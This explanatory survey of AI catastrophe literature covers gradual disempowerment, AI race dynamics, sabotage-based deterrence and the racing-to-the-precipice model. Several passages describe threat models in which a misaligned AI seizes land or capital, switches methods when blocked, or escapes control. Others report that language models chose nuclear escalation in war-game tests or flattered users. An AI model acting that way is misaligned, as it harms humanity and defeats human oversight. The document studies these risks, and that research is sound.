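Redistribution is most useful at the second step. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that when wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could make more copies until those wages barely covered the cost of running them, or governments could tax the wages at over 50% and give people the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI systems could operate as a kind of corporation, adds that such taxes might do less harm than taxes on people, because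 a person may work less when taxes rise, while an AI may have no sense of leisure. People would also still be able to vote.

But redistribution requires a government willing to do it. A government funded by taxes on workers needs those workers to be productive and reasonably cooperative. If it instead taxes AI and pays everyone an allowance, it no longer needs the workers, and its citizens depend on it entirely. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get most of their revenue from resources such as oil and can be less attentive to their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that governments should introduce a tax on AI before they lose the incentive to.

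Rentier states are good evidence that people can lose influence when a government no longer needs their taxes, but much weaker evidence that people will starve. Saudi Arabia has spent a great deal of oil money on its citizens, so the token tax paper describes it poorly when it says that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. However, Saudi rulers still need people as soldiers, police and officials, and have reason to fear a revolt. A government run by AI might have neither motive, so the comparison can't settle what it would do.

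Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and people receive 60 of them. AI then makes the economy a hundred times larger, while people's share falls from 60% to 1%. They now receive 100 of the 10,000 units produced, so they are richer than before but have little say over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

Now suppose that AI companies want farmland for power stations and data centres, and food becomes fifty times as expensive. Feeding everyone would cost 500 units, but people have only 100. Kulveit and colleagues call this absolute disempowerment, meaning that people can't meet their basic needs even though the economy as a whole is very rich.

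The example leaves out who owns the land. If people own it, the higher price makes the owners richer, and they can keep growing food. Those without land might starve, which would be a catastrophe, but rising prices could not starve everyone unless people also lost all their farmland.

People could lose their physical capital by selling it, though the last owners would have to be very short-sighted. Otherwise someone would have to take it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a possible conflict over energy, land and minerals between two economies, one human and one run by AI. A sufficiently capable AI might then ignore human property rights and seize all physical capital, after which people's incomes could be zero and no redistribution policy would matter. The rest of the paper assumes that this doesn't happen. If such a seizure led to extinction,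 the direct cause would be loss of control, and lost jobs would at most have made the seizure easier.

### Disempowerment, collapse and extinction

Much of the case for gradual replacement is about disempowerment rather than death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint, in which people may remain numerous and prosperous but have lost their influence over civilisation and any realistic way to regain it. People often delegate decisions and later take them back, so handing decisions to AI becomes dangerous only when they permanently lose the means to do so.

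Kulveit and colleagues go further and write that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", because it would be global and permanent and people need a lot of resources to flourish. They also suggest that companies might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive, because serving other AI systems would pay better. But they spend much more time on how people might lose power than on how people would die out. They compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they can't understand. People survive in that comparison, although farmers feed cattle only because they are useful.

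Owners of capital and leaders of powerful states would be the last to be displaced. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if developers have solved the technical problem of making AI do what people want, gradual replacement will probably leave a small elite in charge. It offers a guess that the disempowerment of all humans in such a world is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If the elite let everyone else starve, that would be the worst crime in history, but humanity would not be extinct.

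The same essay also tries to give the strongest version of the argument it criticises. In this version, people gradually come to believe that AI systems deserve resources of their own, or they stop caring what happens in 20 years. They prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. Anyone who objects uses AI less and so controls a shrinking share of the economy. This could happen to the elite too, since rich people can also adopt bad ideas. It is a more convincing account of how everyone could be disempowered than one that relies on prices alone. But it isn't clear that people would keep giving things away once they were short of food.

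Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another route, in which society breaks down instead of running smoothly without people. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, on which a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or does irreparable damage.

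Her example of an accumulative catastrophe takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. AI has also enabled mass surveillance and flooded the public with convincing fakes, so people no longer trust their governments or each other. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

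In this scenario, economic displacement is a risk factor because it leaves people poorer and angrier, and so less able to cope with a blackout that a healthier society might have survived. The attack is also only part of the explanation, because some other shock might have done the same damage to a society that fragile.

Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a crisis in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it doesn't show that no one would survive. People in remote places who grow their own food would be among the least affected if financial markets and power grids failed. Her argument is about existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse, and it would need further steps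 to show that humanity would go extinct.

The decisive and accumulative hypotheses describe how a catastrophe develops, which is a separate question from whether something is a direct cause or a risk factor. A slow process can also be a direct cause. If competition took away people's food over fifty years, it would still be a direct cause of the resulting deaths.

### Hunger as a mediator

Even if the argument shows that competition could lead to extinction, people would still die of hunger or thirst, so one could say that competition is only a risk factor and that the loss of food or land is the direct cause.

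A misaligned AI would also need a method of causing extinction, such as a pathogen, but it can still be considered a direct cause because it can switch methods when people block one. Critch's stories suggest that competition can be just as hard to block. If regulators stop companies from automating one kind of work, the pressure to automate other kinds remains, and the outcome may be the same.

Competition most closely resembles an AI that has nothing against people and kills them only to take their land. If the world's governments reserved enough farmland to feed everyone, such an AI would try to take the reserve because the land is useful to it. Under competition, a government might convert part of its reserve into data centres to get ahead, and its rivals might then do the same. If that continued until the farmland was gone, it would be strange to call competition only a background factor.

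However, an AI that wants the land will keep looking for ways around whatever protects it, while competition has no plan. Governments also have a strong reason to protect the reserve, because their leaders need food too. Every government would have to trade away the last of the food for an advantage. Competition therefore counts as a direct cause only if the pressure is strong enough to overcome every protection people put in its way. This condition restates the third premise, that nobody can stop the competition, which is the least secure part of the argument.

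Critch suggests two remedies, making sure that every AI system cares strongly about human survival and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level. These also help to separate the possible causes. If the first remedy would be enough by itself, it makes sense to blame misaligned AI and regard competition as a reason that developers failed to fix the misalignment. If people would die even with AI that does what its operators want, competition looks much more like the cause. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* leans towards the first view, and Kulveit and colleagues hold the second.

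### Competition after the finish line

This argument depends on continued competition. Hendrycks assumes that many AI systems will compete over many generations, which he finds more plausible than one system suddenly taking control. Critch's scenario also requires rival companies, which keep automating because they fear falling behind.

If a race has a finish line, the winner has no rival left to keep up with and could reserve as much farmland as it liked to feed people. If the winner were an AI that nobody controlled, everyone might still die, but the cause would be the AI's goals rather than continuing pressure to compete. If the winner were a government or a company, it might rule the world forever and keep people alive. The race could still have been a risk factor by making a bad winner more likely.

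Gradual replacement does not require a race between laboratories either. Hendrycks imagines an optimistic but, in his view, highly improbable future in which a single well-meaning laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI. It sells the technology so cheaply that nobody else develops their own, and all AI reflects the good intentions of its researchers. Yet its customers would still compete with each other. Two shipping companies that bought the same obedient AI would each have a reason to replace their staff before the other did. A treaty that stopped laboratories from developing better AI would not stop companies from replacing people with the AI they already had. A race between laboratories would make AI good enough to replace nearly everyone sooner, but most of the competition that followed would be between the companies using it.

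States are a partial exception because they use AI as well as racing to develop it. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence and economic planning to lose ground to countries that give AI more power. If the AI race has no finish line, this rivalry could be part of it. An army that had put AI in command could not safely go back to human officers while its rival's AI was still in charge, and in an endless race it might never be safe to do so.

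## The routes by which a race could raise or lower the risk

In gradual replacement, competition is hard to separate from whatever kills people. An AI race could also contribute to extinction through intermediate causes that are easier to separate from it, because each could happen without a race.

| What a race makes more likely | Direct cause it feeds | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers put less effort into safety | Loss of control | Safety standards that every developer has to meet |
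| Researchers and society have less time to prepare | Loss of control, engineered pathogens | Slower development, or AI that speeds up the preparations too |
| Rivals keep secrets and stop cooperating | Loss of control | Shared safety research, and inspections that both sides trust |
| Armies hand decisions to AI | War | Time for people to check a warning before anyone launches |
| A state attacks because it fears falling behind | War | Evidence that its rival is not about to gain a decisive lead |

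The best-known route is reduced safety effort. A developer that spends an extra month on testing loses a month to its rivals, so it may test less when they are close behind. Researchers have built several formal models of when this happens and how much it matters. The other routes would remain even if every laboratory tested as carefully as before.

### Losing the race

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence between the United States and China: a country might lose the race, the race might lead to war, and humanity might lose control of AI.

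Losing the race is not in itself an extinction risk, because the losing country's people could survive even if they had to obey a foreign government forever. The risk of extinction depends more on how far leaders would go to avoid losing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to communism was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that officials could reason the same way about AI and accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control of it because they considered falling behind unacceptable.

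### Less time and more secrecy

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why time matters. Each developer has a safety range, the level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. A developer is safe as long as its frontier stays inside its safety range. If racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before a better one replaces it.

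Suppose researchers need nine months with one generation of AI to learn how to control the next. If a new generation arrives every year, they finish with three months to spare. If a race shortens the interval to six months, the next generation arrives three months before they finish. The developer could wait, but in a race it would lose ground to its rivals. Testing also does little to reduce the risk if the developer won't stop when a test reveals a dangerous system.

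Supporters of faster development can reply that safety research speeds up too. Researchers learn more from studying capable systems than weak ones, and AI can do some of the research itself. In this example, AI assistants that cut the nine months to four and a half would solve the problem. This is a good reply about technical research, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that racing developers would assign enough of their AI to safety rather than to building the next system. Laws, treaties and public debate also take time, and AI can speed them up only a little. If AI that could help design a pathogen arrived before governments had decided who may use it, a terrorist could still get help from it even if it were perfectly obedient.

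Secrecy makes both problems worse. A laboratory that fears imitation hides its research, so others may repeat failures they never heard about. It may even keep a reliable method of controlling AI to itself, because publishing the method would reveal how its systems work. A rival could then lose control of an AI because it lacked a method that another laboratory already had.

Rivals can lower the risk by sharing safety methods, even if they don't trust each other much. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries have the same reason to share ways of controlling AI, since nobody gains if a rival loses control. The comparison works best for safety methods that don't make AI more capable, because permissive action links don't make warheads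 more powerful. A better way to make AI follow instructions might also make it better at fighting or research.

### Two routes to war

A race could put AI in charge of military decisions without anyone planning it. As armies adopt faster weapons, commanders have less time to decide how to respond, so they leave more decisions to AI. In a crisis, one side's system could then mistake an ambiguous signal for an attack, with no time for anyone to correct it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that automated systems, frightened people and incomplete information could together produce a war without any AI deciding to start one.

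Several nuclear states have given assurances that people will stay in charge of launches, but Rendall and colleagues are not sure that all of them would honor them. The Soviet Union built the "dead hand" system to help ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders, and a weaker state that was losing ground might want something similar.

There is some evidence that AI would handle such decisions badly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites tests by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which language models made military and diplomatic decisions. In some cases the models chose a full nuclear attack to de-escalate a conflict. Those were general-purpose models from 2024 or earlier, so we can't infer from the tests how a system built for the job would behave. Such a system might be calmer than a frightened general, but the results suggest that nobody should assume so.

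The other route to war is a preventive attack. A state might fear that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down the missiles it launches in retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this. But a state could still attack out of a mistaken fear, and mistakes are likely because AI capabilities are much harder to assess than the size of a missile arsenal.

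Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they could not be sure that cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme. They could bomb the rival's data centres instead, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power over research that looks harmless. However, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Disbelief in superintelligence makes a preventive war less likely, but it also leaves leaders less worried about losing control of AI.

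Both routes add more to the risk of catastrophe than to the risk of extinction, since even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

### Whether a country should race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They define racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive a country's decisions about AI. They begin with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, then change them step by step. Each payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one of two countries, and only the order of the numbers matters.

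| | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| If a decisive lead is also less likely | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| If cooperation also works | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

At the start, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The dangers make a race worse for both countries, but each still scores 4 rather than 3 by racing if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. So showing that a race is dangerous is not enough to make either country hold back.

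Racing becomes less attractive if winning is worth less. Being one generation ahead may not let a country dominate the others, and a much longer lead would be hard to keep. Rivals could steal the leader's models, for example. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five protects against the best-equipped states.

Both countries then do best if both hold back, although each would still race if it expected the other to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

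Their case does not depend on extinction. They count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and the dangers they list include misaligned AI, the misuse of obedient AI, preventive war and gradual replacement. Racing could be a terrible idea for these reasons even if it hardly changed the probability that everyone dies.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the danger of extinction might not stop a race in the way that the danger of retaliation has helped to prevent nuclear war. A country that considers a nuclear first strike will gain by it only if the value of victory, V, is high enough:

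V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the attacker's loss from the attack itself. With invented values of π = 10%, D = 100 and I = 2, victory would have to be worth more than 920. If retaliation were twice as damaging, victory would have to be worth more than 1,820, so a country has more reason to wait when the war would be worse.

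This works because a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. In an AI race, waiting offers no such safety. If the rival succeeds, it dominates the country that waited, and if it loses control of its AI, both countries suffer the catastrophe. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't necessarily make waiting more attractive. But this reasoning depends on the rival going ahead anyway. If one country's restraint makes the other slow down or take more care, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, then waiting provides some safety.

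### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way to stop a rival that won't hold back. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang had told Trump in a newspaper ad to win "the AI War", but the three argue against trying to win by building superintelligence first. They expect that rivals would sabotage the project of any country close to building it, and they want to turn this threat into a stable form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

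Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states could deter each other from fully automating AI research by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. In fully automated research, AI systems would design their successors with hardly any human oversight. States would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these threats are believable because AI projects are easy targets, dependent on fragile supply chains and on data centres that are too big and hot to put underground easily. Once states could disrupt each other's projects, they would have a reason to accept inspections instead.

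Critics mostly doubt that the threat would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that AI deterrence is unlike nuclear deterrence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, finds that the proposal fails to meet conditions for stable deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line. It also warns that AI could go from automated research to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND object that a state has little to lose by ignoring the threat, since giving up its project would be about as bad as having it destroyed.

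Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts expect the process to take months or years, and that sabotage can slow a rival even if the threat of it doesn't deter them. They add that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a state might not notice that AI in a foreign data centre had begun to design its successor, whereas a power grid failure would be obvious.

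Sabotage may also get harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects become well protected against spies and hackers, missiles will be the only way left to sabotage them. A state might then start a nuclear war by firing at a data centre that it wrongly believed held a dangerous system.

Deterrence by sabotage (MAIM) could prevent a loss of control, but it relies on threats that could lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an unrestrained race also risks war, so deterrence should be compared with such a race. They may be right, and a loss of control seems more likely than a nuclear war to kill everyone. MAIM could therefore reduce the risk of extinction even if it made nuclear war more likely.

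### How racing could reduce the risk

Some people think racing makes extinction less likely because it keeps a careful developer ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should build up a "healthy lead" over China. He said it could then use part of that lead to make AI safe, and negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. A careful developer that needs six extra months to test a system can take them and still finish first if it is a year ahead, but not if it is only two months ahead.

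This argument assumes that the leader is more careful, that it can keep its lead, and that it will be willing to stop racing and give up some of that lead when the time comes. Rendall and colleagues dispute the last assumption in particular, because the Trump administration has called for "global AI dominance" but shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They add that China might attack before the United States had won, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power at home. The argument might justify American efforts to stay ahead of China, but it gives two equally careful American companies no reason to race each other.

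Another argument for racing is that close competition prevents any one actor from monopolizing power. Other countries could not rely on a monopolist's promises. Hendrycks and Khoja think that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises of peace, because a state with the only superintelligence might be able to destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation. If several countries had equally capable AI, they could hold each other in check.

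The main danger of a monopoly is permanent dictatorship, which need not kill anyone. A balance of power also requires more developers of dangerous AI, each of which could lose control of it. If each of five developers has a 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is about 23% (1 − 0.95^5), assuming the risks are independent. Competition would still be safer if the other four could contain the AI that escaped. Whether they could is the main point in dispute, and it depends on whether AI makes attack or defence easier. Inspections or the threat of sabotage may also prevent a monopoly without a race.

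The third argument is that slowing down now could lead to a faster jump later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even if sabotage stopped work in the largest data centres, algorithms and chips would keep improving elsewhere. Suppose these improvements double a data centre's effective computing power every year. After a three-year halt, the first new system could have eight times the effective computing power of the last one. Without the halt, developers would have built systems with two and four times the power first, and might have discovered problems while they were still small enough to fix.

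This would make a halt more dangerous only if the halt ended suddenly and researchers would have learned more from the intermediate systems it skipped than from three extra years with the existing ones. Governments could avoid the jump by allowing twice the computing power first, then four times and then eight, though they would have to keep the agreement in force while the temptation to break it grew. A race could also produce a jump if the leader used AI to improve AI as quickly as possible. The argument therefore supports steady progress better than it supports racing, because steady progress lets developers build the intermediate systems without rushing their safety tests.

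### The net effect

A race can thus make extinction more likely in some ways and less likely in others. Suppose a careful country is deciding whether to race a reckless one, using invented numbers for illustration. The careful country has a 70% chance of reaching superintelligence first if it holds back and a 90% chance if it races. Whoever gets there first might lose control and kill everyone, with a probability of 20% if the reckless country wins and 5% if the careful country wins without racing. Racing makes the careful country less careful, which raises its own probability to 10%.

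- Without racing: 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%
- With racing: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%

In this example, racing makes extinction more likely, even though it makes the reckless country less likely to win. But if racing raised the careful country's probability of losing control to only 7%, the total probability of extinction would be 8.3%, and racing would make extinction less likely. The result changes when the careful country's probability of losing control reaches about 8.3%, and nobody can measure such a probability to within a percentage point or two.

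Anyone who calls a race a risk factor therefore has to argue that its harmful effects are larger than its protective ones. Listing ways a race could kill or save people is not enough. If the protective effects were larger, the race would be a security factor overall, even though it made some of the direct causes more likely.

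## The racing-to-the-precipice model

In the example of the careful country and the reckless one, the answer depended on how much less careful the first country became when it raced. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a model that calculates this loss of care instead of assuming it. The journal *AI & Society* published a later version of the paper in 2016, and several newer models extend the original.

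### The rules

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which covers its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

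Each team draws its capability uniformly at random from the range 0 to µ, where µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team can tie with the strongest by skipping every precaution while the strongest takes them all. If µ is 10, doing so closes only a tenth of the gap between them.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at e = 0.4 a rival's success is 40% as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost would have high enmity even towards a rival it liked.

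Even a team that badly wants to win has some reason to be careful, because in this model a team that wins with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster and gains nothing from winning. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that if precautions had only drawbacks, no team would take any, with or without competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, which depends on what the teams know about each other.

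### When nobody knows any team's capability

In one case of the model, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this situation because, although laboratories knew how many researchers and computers they had, nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work.

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both choose a safety level of 0.8, either can gain by cutting its own level slightly. Cutting to 0.79 raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to about 51%. An extra win is worth about 0.8 to the team, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.008. However, the team would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now 0.01 less likely to end well, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The rival has the same reason to cut, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss from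 a further 0.01 cut are both 0.005.

In general, a small cut ε gains a team ε × es/µ and costs it ε/n. The two are equal when

s = µ / (en).

If µ is at least en, cutting brings no gain even from complete safety, so every team chooses s = 1.

For the two teams in the example, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.5, or 50%. Each team has an even chance of winning, and its AI has an even chance of working, so its expected payoff is only 0.25. If both had chosen complete safety, each could have expected 0.5. They are in the same trap as the two laboratories that both hurried although both would have preferred to test.

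Lower enmity can remove the incentive to cut corners. At e = 0.5, a team gets half the value of success when its rival succeeds, so winning adds only the other half. That gain is too small to justify cutting corners, so the probability of disaster is zero.

### When each team knows only its own capability

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A weak team has little reason to be careful, because its precautions matter only if it wins, and it rarely does. A strong team has more to lose from a disaster because it wins often. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests a related idea on a different race game.

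Let s(x) be the safety level of a team with capability x, and s′(x) the rate at which safety rises with capability. The team wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1). The team's expected loss from cutting safety by ε is therefore ε(x/µ)^(n−1).

The gain is larger than one might expect. Stronger teams spend part of their advantage on safety, so the scores are closer together than the capabilities. A team that cuts its safety by ε can overtake rivals that are up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) more capable. Setting the gain equal to the cost and simplifying gives

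(n − 1) × e × s(x) = x × (1 − s′(x)).

The solution is

s(x) = x / (1 + e(n − 1)),

or 1 if that is smaller.

With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability, so a team with capability 0.9 chooses 0.45. When µ is 1, the stronger team has an average capability of 2/3, so its average safety level is 1/3 and the probability of disaster is 2/3, or about 67%. Even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, the same level every team chose when teams had no information. At e = 0.5, each team's safety level is its capability divided by 1.5, and the probability of disaster falls to about 56%.

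### When everyone knows every capability

If everyone knows every team's capability, only the two strongest teams affect the result. Let ∆ be the gap between their capabilities. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − ∆, so winning is worth slightly less than s − ∆ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up will stay behind as long as

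(1 − e)s ≥ s − ∆, or s ≤ ∆/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of ∆/e, the highest that won't tempt the runner-up to overtake it. If the gap ∆ is at least e, the leader can choose complete safety.

At e = 1, the leader's safety level equals the gap. For two teams with µ = 1, the average gap is 1/3, so the probability of disaster is again 2/3. At e = 0.5, any gap of 0.5 or more gives complete safety, and the probability of disaster falls to about 42%.

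Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives these formulas:

| What the teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k, otherwise k^n/((n + 1)µ^n), where k = 1 + e(n − 1) |
| Every capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e, otherwise the same plus (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) |

With µ = 1, they give the following probabilities:

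| Teams | Enmity | Nothing known | Own capability known | Every capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The model mostly shows whether a given change raises or lowers the risk. Its results are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for real laboratories.

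### Why more information can be dangerous

The most surprising result is that the teams are always safest when they know nothing. To see why, take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, where the stronger one has a capability of 0.9. The probability of disaster depends on the rival as follows:

| What the teams know | Rival's capability is 0.8 | Rival's capability is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
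| Their own capability | 55% | 55% |
| Every capability | 90% | 20% |

When teams know each other's capabilities, a close race becomes very dangerous, because the leader can take hardly any precautions without losing its lead. A one-sided race becomes safer, because the leader knows it can take its time. With these values of µ and e, the added danger in close races outweighs the added safety in one-sided ones.

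Knowing only one's own capability is dangerous when both teams are weak. If their capabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.15 and the probability of disaster is 85%. The same two teams would have chosen a level of 0.5 if they hadn't known they were weak.

In the model, danger does not always increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own, although Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that it does. Their formulas show that when enmity (e) is 0.5 and µ is 1, telling every team every capability is safer than letting each team know only its own. When e is 1, the two are equally dangerous for any µ up to 1. But when e is 1 and µ is 10, the probability of disaster for two teams rises from zero if neither knows any capability to 1.3% if each knows only its own and 9.7% if both know both.

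The order changes because the two kinds of information are dangerous in different situations. If each team knows only its own capability, a disaster requires a weak winner, and therefore two weak teams, which quickly becomes unlikely as µ grows. If everyone knows everything, a disaster requires only that the top two teams be close in capability, which can happen even when both are very capable.

The result also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the model and find that public information is riskier than private information only if a small lead makes victory very likely. When luck matters more, cutting corners in a close race no longer guarantees a win, so teams that know they are close have less reason to cut them.

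Emery-Xu and colleagues also give historical examples on both sides. The Soviet Union's launch of *Sputnik*, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 intensified a race by showing Americans that the Soviet programme was further along than they had thought. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. But better information might have prevented much of the missile race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 such missiles, compared with 40 American ones.

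These cases show that what a country knows about its rival can change how fast it goes. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a country can speed up by spending more money without dropping any precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might keep their progress secret when enmity is high or capability matters a lot. They add that secrecy can make it harder to reduce enmity by building trust. In the model, though, secrecy covers only a team's capability, and a laboratory could hide that and still share its safety methods.

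### Extra teams and lower enmity

Adding teams usually increases the danger. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning, so adding teams means each bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. If every team knows every team's capability, adding teams puts more of them in the same range of capability, so the average gap between the top two, µ/(n + 1), shrinks.

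If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger. Every team chooses less safety when it has more rivals, but the strongest of many teams is likely to be stronger than the strongest of two, and strong teams take more care. Suppose µ is 5 and e is 0.5. With two teams, each takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5, so the winner is unsafe only if both are below 1.5, which happens 9% of the time. The resulting probability of disaster is 3%. With five teams, each takes risks if its capability is below 3. All five are below 3 about 8% of the time, but the winner is then usually close to 3 and fairly careful, so the probability of disaster is only 1.3%.

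Armstrong and colleagues say that extra teams certainly make matters worse when µ is low, but their formula allows an exception when enmity (e) is also very low. At µ = 1 and e = 0.1, adding a third team reduces the probability of disaster from 39.4% to 37.5%. This difference is too small to base a policy on, and they recommend encouraging teams to merge in most situations.

In the model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety. One commenter on *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, concluded that people should hope for a monopoly. But the model measures only the risk of disaster, so a monopolist who used a working AI to rule the world forever would count as a success.

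Reducing enmity helps no matter how much the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and setting up joint projects. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", in which companies promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. This makes losing the race less bad for a company, because some of the winner's profits go to causes the loser also values.

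If enmity is 1 and the companies pledge half of the prize, but value donated money half as much as money they keep, the pledge reduces the effective enmity to 2/3, according to the formula in Bova and colleagues' paper. For two companies with µ = 1, this lowers the probability of disaster from 50% to 25% if they know nothing, and from 67% to 52% if they know everything. However, the companies have to believe that the winner will pay, and a winner with a superintelligence might be able to ignore a contract.

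### What rivalry does in the model

The number of teams, their enmity and their information affect the danger only by changing the winner's safety level. If the winning team chose s = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 50% whether the team was afraid of a rival or lazy. Armstrong and colleagues assume that carelessness makes a disaster more likely and don't try to explain how the AI would cause one.

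By the blocking test, an AI race is therefore a risk factor in this model, because if inspectors could force every team to choose complete safety, the teams could go on racing and hating each other without any danger. This is not evidence that real races are only risk factors, since the model's rules allow a race to do harm only by leading teams to choose less than complete safety.

The disaster in the model could also be many things besides extinction. Bova and colleagues note that it could be an accident that leads to a complete ban on the technology, as long as it is equally bad for every team. If one in ten disasters killed everyone, a 50% probability of disaster would mean a 5% probability of extinction.

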